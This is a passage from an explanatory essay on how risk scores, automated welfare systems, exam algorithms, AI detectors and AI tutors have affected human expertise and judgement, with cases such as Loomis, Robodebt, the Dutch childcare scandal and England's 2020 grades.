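If a court could identify its best judges, it could let them override the tool and hold the others to the tool's recommendations. But to identify them, it would need a long record of each judge's cases, which new judges don't have. It would also have to tell most of its judges that a formula makes better decisions than they do.

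### *State v. Loomis*

American courts have generally allowed risk scores as long as judges make the final decision. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors connected the car to a drive-by shooting. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

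Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. COMPAS's owner kept its method secret, so he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy. The score described how groups of similar people had behaved, although he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

The court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score alongside other evidence and may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about how it classifies minority offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand how COMPAS worked.

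These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but neither he nor the appeal court had a good way to check. In Dane County, judges and the tool agreed in 70% of cases even when the judges hadn't seen the recommendation, so agreement in a single case is very weak evidence that the tool influenced the judge. The warnings have a similar weakness because they call for caution without specifying how much less weight a judge should give the score.

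### Generative AI in judges' chambers

A generative assistant can affect a judge's view of the law and the facts as well as her prediction of a defendant's behavior. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after AI tools introduced errors into them. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025) reports that in Judge Julien Neals's chambers in New Jersey, a law school intern did research with ChatGPT, and the resulting order quoted passages that didn't exist. In Mississippi, a clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool. In a letter to the courts' administrators, Wingate (2025) identified the ruling as a temporary restraining order in a case brought by the Jackson Federation of Teachers.

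Both judges said the rulings had skipped their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). So these cases don't show that a normal review would have missed the errors. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each case it cites, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

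Printing the cases is a good way to catch invented ones. It won't catch a real case the AI has misdescribed unless somebody reads the printout, and it can't reveal a relevant case the AI missed.

Federal judges have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. The courts didn't publish it, but they described it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. Under the guidance, judges should not delegate core judicial functions to AI and should check all AI-generated content themselves, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Reuters story. As of September 2026, the judiciary's AI task force had drawn up 30 recommendations and expected to offer more guidance within a year.

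It isn't obvious which tasks are core judicial functions. Deciding who wins is surely one, but summarizing the facts can also influence who wins. Other uses of AI take over much less of the judge's role. People without lawyers filed 49% of last year's appeals in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and they often wrote them by hand. The court has used AI to turn these papers into readable text, which makes it easier for judges to consider their arguments.

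*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%). Only two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and the same number said they used it to make decisions.

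The true figures may be higher or lower, since more than three quarters of the judges didn't reply. Judges also disagree about what counts as using AI. Fifteen reported using particular AI tools but then said they didn't use AI in their work. One judge doesn't use AI but has a spouse who uses it and passes on the research.

Judges may know even less about what their staff do. About 40% said that other people in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some didn't know whether their staff used it. A quarter had no official policy on AI use, and 20.4% formally prohibited it. One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one too. Because she had already done the research, she was in a good position to notice that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

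Judges' use of AI has probably grown since the survey. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (March 2026) reported that federal judges were increasingly trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, had used it during a hearing to research a question that came up.

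Jaitley and colleagues measured how often judges use AI, and not whether it changes their rulings. Some of the judges worried about losing skills.

### Have the tools displaced judges' judgement?

Risk scores appear to have influenced judges without replacing their judgement. Judges in Virginia, Kentucky and Dane County often departed from the recommendations. Decisions shifted most in Kentucky.

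Judges also relied on other people's recommendations long before they had software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who starts following a risk score may be replacing the prosecutor's judgement more than her own.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the declining influence of Virginia's risk scores should ease fears of automation bias. The decline is reassuring about those scores, but judges may find a fluent draft ruling harder to ignore than a number they don't find useful.

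The Dane County trial would probably not have detected a loss of skill. The same judges decided cases with and without the recommendation, so if using it had made them worse at assessing defendants, the loss would have affected both groups of cases and not shown up in the comparison. Judges could also learn to guess the recommendation in cases where they didn't see it, which would make the tool's influence look smaller than it was. Researchers could avoid both problems by randomly assigning the tool to judges instead of cases, and withdrawing it after a few years.

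Even that trial would miss some of the slowest effects. Virginia's judges had sentenced people for years before they started using risk scores, and had their own views on how to treat a 19-year-old. A judge who has never set bail or passed sentence without a score might not know when to depart from it. Today's senior judges learned to write rulings without AI, but some of the clerks now using it will be judges in twenty years.

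## Where does officials' judgement go when government decisions are automated?

A judge who gets a risk score still hears the case, but some government agencies let software decide ordinary cases from start to finish. These agencies still need human judgement, because a statute rarely specifies how to treat every kind of income or household, and somebody has to decide that before a computer can apply the rule.

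In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced where officials' judgement went as two Dutch agencies automated their decisions. They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's concept of the "street-level bureaucrat", a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what those citizens get.

Officials at the student grants department once decided who was gifted enough and poor enough for a scholarship, and how much to pay. In the mid-1960s the department began using computers to store records and print letters. Standard letters required standard categories of decision, which required standard information, so automating each step led the department to formalise the step before. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level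 bureaucracy. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided. In the late 1990s students began entering the data themselves. At this stage, the system level, almost the only staff who handled individual cases were those who dealt with objections.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could hear the remaining cases. Then a new law replaced most of this with fixed penalties. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central collection agency sent out fines that no official had looked at.

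Discretion didn't disappear from either agency. It moved to the people who designed the systems, who had to define vague terms and turn the law into steps a computer could follow. Bovens and Zouridis argue that these designers make policy just as the caseworkers did. The student grants system, for example, contained one particular reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. Until then, that reading had applied to every student. (Whether anybody gave designers the authority to make such choices is a separate question.)

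A law in "if this, then that" form is easier to program than one that tells an official to weigh several interests. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

### What the caseworker knew

Officials in the old grants department knew many of their students and checked on their progress by phoning them or asking the dean. When a shopkeeper had no proper accounts, an official could estimate what the family lived on. But the same officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. An agency that automates loses both local knowledge and prejudice, and the officials themselves may not have been able to tell them apart.

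A caseworker can also notice that a case is unusual. Under the old traffic system, a driver who showed that a speed sign had been missing could get the fine reduced. The 1990 law ended that, and the collection agency wasn't set up to consider such circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis call this digital rigidity. In both agencies a person looked at a case only if the citizen objected, so citizens had to notice for themselves that the rule didn't fit their case. If 1,000 of an agency's decisions are unusual in this way and one person in ten objects, staff see 100 of them, and the system's designers may never learn about the other 900.

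Automation also makes it harder to find anyone who can explain a decision. A police officer at the roadside knows why she stopped the car, but a help-desk worker reading out the computer's result didn't make the decision and may not know the rule behind it. At first the Dutch collection agency didn't even print its telephone number on the fines.

Even so, Bovens and Zouridis thought automation had nearly perfected the application of the law. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions became much more lawful when an expert system covered the whole of a case. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of a case, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level agency, with an official at the computer, may therefore be the worst of the three arrangements. In a 2020 update written with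 Marlies van Eck, they describe agencies that have since begun using data science to decide where to intervene.

All this assumes that the designers try to follow the law. In Australia, the designers of a debt-recovery scheme went ahead with a rule that government lawyers had advised against.

### How Robodebt made debts

Australians who receive income support report their earnings every fortnight, and by law their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. People sometimes report too little, by mistake or on purpose. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, checked for underreporting by comparing people's reports with the annual pay figures that employers sent to the tax office. Each year, compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the person, and if necessary asked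 the employer for details of each payment.

In 2015 the department began replacing this work with the scheme known in Australia as Robodebt. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, the department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It would write to people telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated their benefit on that basis and issued a demand for the difference, often with a 10% penalty.

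Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and that she can earn A$150 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

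| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$125 |
| False overpayment | none | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$5,525, and the penalty raises it to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. Anyone who saw her payslips would know the job had ended in December, but the annual figure doesn't show this.

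Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officers had used it occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the pay was regular. The new scheme used it on everyone who didn't supply better evidence, including people whose letters had gone to an old address. Others got the letter but could not find payslips from five years earlier. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

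The department knew that averaging was unreliable. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) mentions an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but debts shouldn't be based on a method that almost never gives the right amount. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, noticed the flaw in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, his first reaction was "they can't possibly have done that".

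### The people who warned

Some of the earliest doubts about robodebt came from the branch that invented it. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director there, was uneasy in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing.

The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the separate ministry responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 an official there strongly advised against the whole plan. A briefing to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, stated that the scheme would need a change in the law. A few weeks later the proposal went to Cabinet. It did not mention averaging, and it included an assurance that the way income was assessed would not change. The Royal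 Commission concluded that this was likely to mislead ministers.

When the department tested the scheme in 2015, about 60% of the people it tried to contact didn't respond. This meant averaging, supposedly a last resort, would be the usual method. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw that the new process didn't collect the information she needed to work out a debt properly. She told her supervisor and the internal help desk in early 2016, then her directors, and in January 2017 the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor retired that year after warning that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, The Canberra Times reported.

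By then the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. Newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly false debts, and welfare organisations had written to the minister to explain the averaging error. Several young men who had received debt demands killed themselves, and the Royal Commission heard evidence from two of their mothers.

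Outside checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false explanation that Human Services had changed the scheme to deal with the problem. The Ombudsman reported that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers quoted him for years.

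People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated the debts of those who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level of appeal, so other people with the same problem were unlikely to hear of them. In 2018, outside solicitors advised Social Services in a draft that the averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid for the advice but never had it finalised.

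In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging, after two people had brought Federal Court cases and the Solicitor-General had advised that the practice had no legal basis. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.77 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up.

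### Was expertise lost or overruled?

The Australian government had the expertise it needed at the start. Its lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began, and Taylor understood the practical one as soon as she had to work with it. The officials who designed the scheme were not lawyers, and relied on a section of the law that allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. The ministry that could have corrected them tried to, but its advice was dropped from the proposal. Judgement had moved to the designers, as Bovens and Zouridis predicted, but senior officials also protected the designers from people who knew more.

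The rule didn't depend on software. Human Services ran a manual version from July 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still used the annual pay figures to raise a debt if the person didn't reply. In early 2017, after the public outcry, the minister in charge had the department add a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts. Bringing staff back made little difference because they had to apply the same rule.

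Automation made it possible to apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people, but it also removed the conversation in which a compliance officer would have learned that a job had ended in December. The designers wanted as few of these conversations as possible because the savings depended on it. They left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, much as the Dutch collection agency left a number off its own.

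The scheme seems to have later damaged the department's expertise. When the website failed, Human Services brought in many short-term and agency workers to answer questions. Some staff told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) that they felt unprepared and feared giving wrong advice. The Commission recommended that the government look into setting up a college to train the agency's staff. This is weak evidence of deskilling, since nobody tested the staff before or after, but replacing people like Taylor with temporary workers probably reduces an agency's expertise.

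Finding someone to hold responsible took longer still. According to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants 'lost their way' and broke rules* (2024), a review of public servants' conduct found that intimidating leaders had made staff afraid to raise risks, and that no single person was accountable for the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred for investigation, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, also intentionally. The other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The investigators referred nobody for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence.

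### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved a discriminatory algorithm, which people often blame for it, but official inquiries put most of the blame elsewhere.

From 2005, the Dutch tax authority paid working parents an allowance towards childcare. Parents had to keep their details correct and prove what they had paid. If a parent made a mistake, officials often demanded back the whole allowance, not just the part affected. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of answers that an inquiry committee gave to the lower house of parliament, lists errors that led to full repayment, including a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and a failure to document every payment. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. The scandal affected tens of thousands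 of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

The Dutch tax authority used a model that gave each application a risk score to choose which ones officials should check. For some years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who received high-scoring files got no explanation of the score. An official who doesn't know why a file was flagged may look for fraud until she finds an error, especially if she already distrusts foreigners.

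The model selected only some of the victims, and it didn't determine how much parents had to repay. In one notorious case, officials themselves singled out a childcare agency in Eindhoven. A fraud team investigated it, and the tax authority stopped payments to hundreds of its customers.

The biased model made the harm fall more heavily on some groups, but the harm was ruinous because officials demanded full repayment even for a missing signature. If they had picked files at random and still demanded full repayment, they would have ruined just as many innocent families per hundred errors found, though fewer of those families would have been foreign. If they had kept the model but asked only for the money overpaid, they would still have discriminated, but nobody would have owed €10,000 over a missing signature.

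The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the same committee's main report, blames all three branches of the state. Parliament passed badly designed laws and pressed for harsher action against fraud. The government and its agencies treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. Administrative judges knew the results were harsh but did little about them for years, until the highest administrative court changed its approach in October 2019. The committee also found that risk-based checks had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. It did not investigate what officials intended when they used nationality.

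Expertise had begun to suffer before the model could have been the cause. Years of budget cuts had lowered the quality of service, and agencies had to justify their fraud work by the money it recovered, which encouraged them to look for fraud where there was none. As in Australia, an expert's warning went unheeded. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits service, advised that the service had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and her memo became public only in 2020.

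### Screeners who caught the errors

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more freedom to disagree. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, for how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. The county investigates reports with the highest scores by default, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override this.

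For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some inputs and display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed approval. The workers' decisions had changed after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

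This is more encouraging than most of the experiments in which researchers planted errors. The workers knew things the tool didn't take into account, especially what the caller had said, and they could look up the family's history themselves. If a score of 4 appeared beside a long record of earlier reports, they had reason to distrust it. They had also screened calls before the tool existed, and the study doesn't show whether workers who have always had the score would do as well.

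Later research supports the view that the workers' judgement added something. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of decisions with what the tool alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated was 9 percentage points with the workers, and would have been 20 with the tool alone. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better for the children, since some of those screened out may have needed help. For another study that year, Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed workers who had been told little about how the tool worked and felt pressure to agree with it. If that pressure grew, the county could lose the independent judgement that had caught the wrong scores.

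A tool can also help such workers. In a randomised trial in Colorado, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child-protection workers had access to a similar score. Allegheny and Colorado both left the decision with staff who could talk to each other and look at the case, whereas Robodebt's designers tried to do without them.

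### Reviews by chatbot in Washington

In 2025 the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used language models for reviews that agency staff would normally have done. One of its software engineers, who had no experience of government contracting or health care, wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica's June 2025 investigation, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, examined the program's code and results. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the department could do without the contract, but didn't explain how a hospital system works. The model valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000.

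The program marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. The engineer admitted that it made mistakes and said he had expected other people to check the list. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts, though officials may have had other reasons for cancelling them. Staff who understood the contracts still worked at the department, but they had little time to defend them.

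The National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and documentaries, is a clearer case of officials being overruled. Court documents that became public in March 2026 describe how two DOGE employees decided which of its grants to end. They gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked it to say, in no more than 120 characters, whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. The agency had approved the grants after outside scholars reviewed them, and its staff had recently checked them again for conflicts with the new president's orders. DOGE put its own list ahead of the staff's, and the agency ended more than 1,400 grants.

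ChatGPT made it much easier for DOGE to ignore the agency's staff and still appear to have reviewed each project. Without it, two people with no background in the humanities would have had to read more than a thousand files or admit that they hadn't. The staff were no less expert than before, but DOGE already had the political backing to ignore them and could have cancelled the same grants by drawing up a list at random. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, the discretion had moved to whoever wrote the question, and the inclusion of "at all" in it probably determined the outcome for more grants than anything in the applications.

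### The model that Amsterdam gave up

Amsterdam's city government tried to build a welfare-fraud model, called Smart Check, that would avoid the mistakes of the childcare scandal. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project. Smart Check scored welfare applications to choose which ones staff should investigate further. It used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

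The first version still wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones, and men more often than women. The developers adjusted the training data until these gaps had nearly disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. It was now biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women too often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and was no better at finding those who needed investigating. The city dropped the model that November.

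A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from early on, partly because they doubted that the city should treat applicants as suspects at all. The pilot didn't settle that objection or show that the caseworkers were good at their job, since a tool can fail to beat people who are doing badly. The city still has to deal with whatever biases the caseworkers have.

Amsterdam could easily abandon Smart Check because its caseworkers were still examining applications. The city could compare the model with their work, and they could carry on when it failed. Human Services had set out to save money by doing without such staff, and when its website failed, it had to hire temporary workers to answer the phones.

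## What happens when universities automate assessment and selection?

Amsterdam could fall back on caseworkers who knew how to examine a welfare application. Universities train and certify many of the professionals that other institutions fall back on. They usually use the same essay to teach students and to assess them, so if software writes it, the student learns less and the mark becomes a poor measure of what the student can do. Universities also select their students, and in 2020 England tried to base that selection on grades calculated by a formula.

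### England's exam algorithm

On 18 March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. English universities usually offer places before applicants sit A-levels, their final school exams, on condition that they get certain grades. Ofqual, the exam regulator, therefore had to produce grades without exams.

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have got, known as a centre assessment grade (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*). Teachers also ranked their students in each subject from strongest to weakest. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A-level entries earning an A or A* from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Teachers could produce this result without cheating. A teacher with five students who would each probably get an A may reasonably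 put down five As, although in a normal year one or two of them would have a bad day.

Ofqual kept the rankings and, for most classes, discarded the grades. It explained the method in a 319-page report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, and the exam board Pearson drew the steps as a diagram in *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020). For each grade, the main calculation was

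P = C + r(q − p)

where P is the share of the school's 2020 class that should get the grade, and C is the share of its students who got it in recent years. The rest is a correction for stronger or weaker classes. From students' exam results at 16, Ofqual worked out what share of the 2020 class would normally get the grade (q) and what share of the earlier classes would have (p). The last term, r, is the proportion of the 2020 class whose earlier results Ofqual had.

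A hypothetical history class has 20 students. Between 2017 and 2019, 10% of the school's history students got an A and nobody got an A*. This year's class did better at 16, so its predicted share of As (q) is 25%, compared with 20% for the earlier classes (p). Ofqual has everyone's earlier results, so it adds the full difference of 5 percentage points to the school's 10%. The result, P, is 15%, or three As, which go to the top three students in the teacher's ranking. If the teacher predicted six As, the students ranked fourth, fifth and sixth drop to a B, however good they are. If somebody usually failed history at this school, the student ranked last could also fail, even if the teacher expected everyone to pass.

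Three years of results provide little information about a school that enters four students for Latin. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades when a class had about five students or fewer, and combined them with the formula's results when it had between about five and 15. This made statistical sense, but small classes are more common in private schools, so their students more often kept their teachers' generous grades. The share of entries with an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 points at comprehensives.

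Schools published the results on 13 August. Almost 40% of the teachers' assessments had fallen by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Most of these fell by a single grade and about 3% of all assessments fell by two, but many students lost their university place over one grade.

The overall results looked much like those of earlier years, as Ofqual had intended, but that doesn't show that individual students got the right grades. Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year. It used the order of students' actual exam marks instead, which amounted to assuming that teachers would rank perfectly. Ordinary exams are unreliable too. Ofqual's own research from 2018 suggested that in some essay subjects only a little over half of students got the grade a senior examiner would have given them. But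 a student with a disappointing exam result has at least had a chance to do better, which the student in fourth place did not have.

The government and Ofqual abandoned the formula on 17 August, after four days of protests. They had tried to save it by letting students appeal based on their mock exam results, but Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on a Saturday and withdrew them that evening. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models*, regulators across the United Kingdom abandoned their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Students in England then received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Universities had already given away some of the places, and the government had to lift its cap on student numbers.

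The final grades were unfair in a different way, since they rewarded students whose teachers had been optimistic. It might have been better to use the formula to identify schools whose grades looked implausible and ask them why before results day. A teacher could then have explained, for example, that this year's class included the best historian she had ever taught. Public bodies may instead have learned to avoid statistical models. Whittaker, in *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*, reports the statistics regulator's concern that they would become less willing to use them.

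### Who wrote the essay?

Teachers in 2020 at least knew that their students had written the work they were judging. Because lecturers can no longer assume this, many universities have bought AI-text detectors, which estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage.

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model reads the essay and estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. The detector combines these into a number called perplexity:

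perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a low perplexity suggests that one wrote the text. Other detectors are classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI writing until they can tell the two apart. A third method, watermarking, works only if the AI company cooperates, by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that its own software can later recognise.

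None of these gives a lecturer the kind of evidence she has when she finds a copied paragraph and its source. People also write predictably, especially in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Detectors have improved since. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector flagged almost none of the longer passages written by people.

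Even a good detector can accuse many innocent people. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through one that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The reliability of an accusation depends on how many students are cheating:

| Essays written by AI | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 99 | 55% |
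| 500 (5%) | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |

The true rate of AI use is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 18% of British undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work. With a rate that low, most flags would be right, but the university would still accuse about 80 honest students for every 10,000 essays. If false flags were random, an honest student who submitted 30 essays over her degree would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one. In practice, they probably fall repeatedly on students whose natural style resembles a language model's.

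Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Staff had used an AI detector from the software company Turnitin, and some students had to hand over their notes and internet search histories to show that they had done the work. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for her first job. A senior official said the figures were substantially overstated, and that the university dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

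A dismissed case doesn't prove that the student was innocent, and some of the cases the university upheld may have been mistakes. The investigators often had no good way to find out. A student can't easily prove that she wrote an essay, and a lecturer can't reliably tell by reading it. In a test at the University of Reading, published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to online exams on behalf of 33 invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, didn't question 94% of the AI-written answers, and on average gave them higher marks than real students' answers.

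A university that switches off its AI detector may accuse fewer innocent students but certify more who can't do the work. It can avoid this trade-off by watching students work or asking them about it afterwards. Supervised exams and oral questioning take more staff time than software, and a three-hour exam is a poor test of whether someone can write a dissertation. But both methods test what students can do alone, which researchers also need to know to find out whether AI helps students learn.

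### Does an AI tutor teach?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The students practised maths in class and then took an exam on the same material without help. During practice, some had only their books and notes, some used "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some used "GPT Tutor", which drew on teachers' guidance about each problem and gave hints instead of answers.

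Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had used books and notes, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about the same as the book group. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. The students didn't notice that they had learned less. A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both versions were a success, though neither led to better exam results than books and notes.

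The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues recruited 30 instructors with 2,379 students in the autumn of 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 to add the assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

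Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which could more easily be due to chance. Recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

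This result is questionable because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, and the same 15% applied in the matched courses, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations each, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. A few questions to a chatbot seem unlikely to have that effect.

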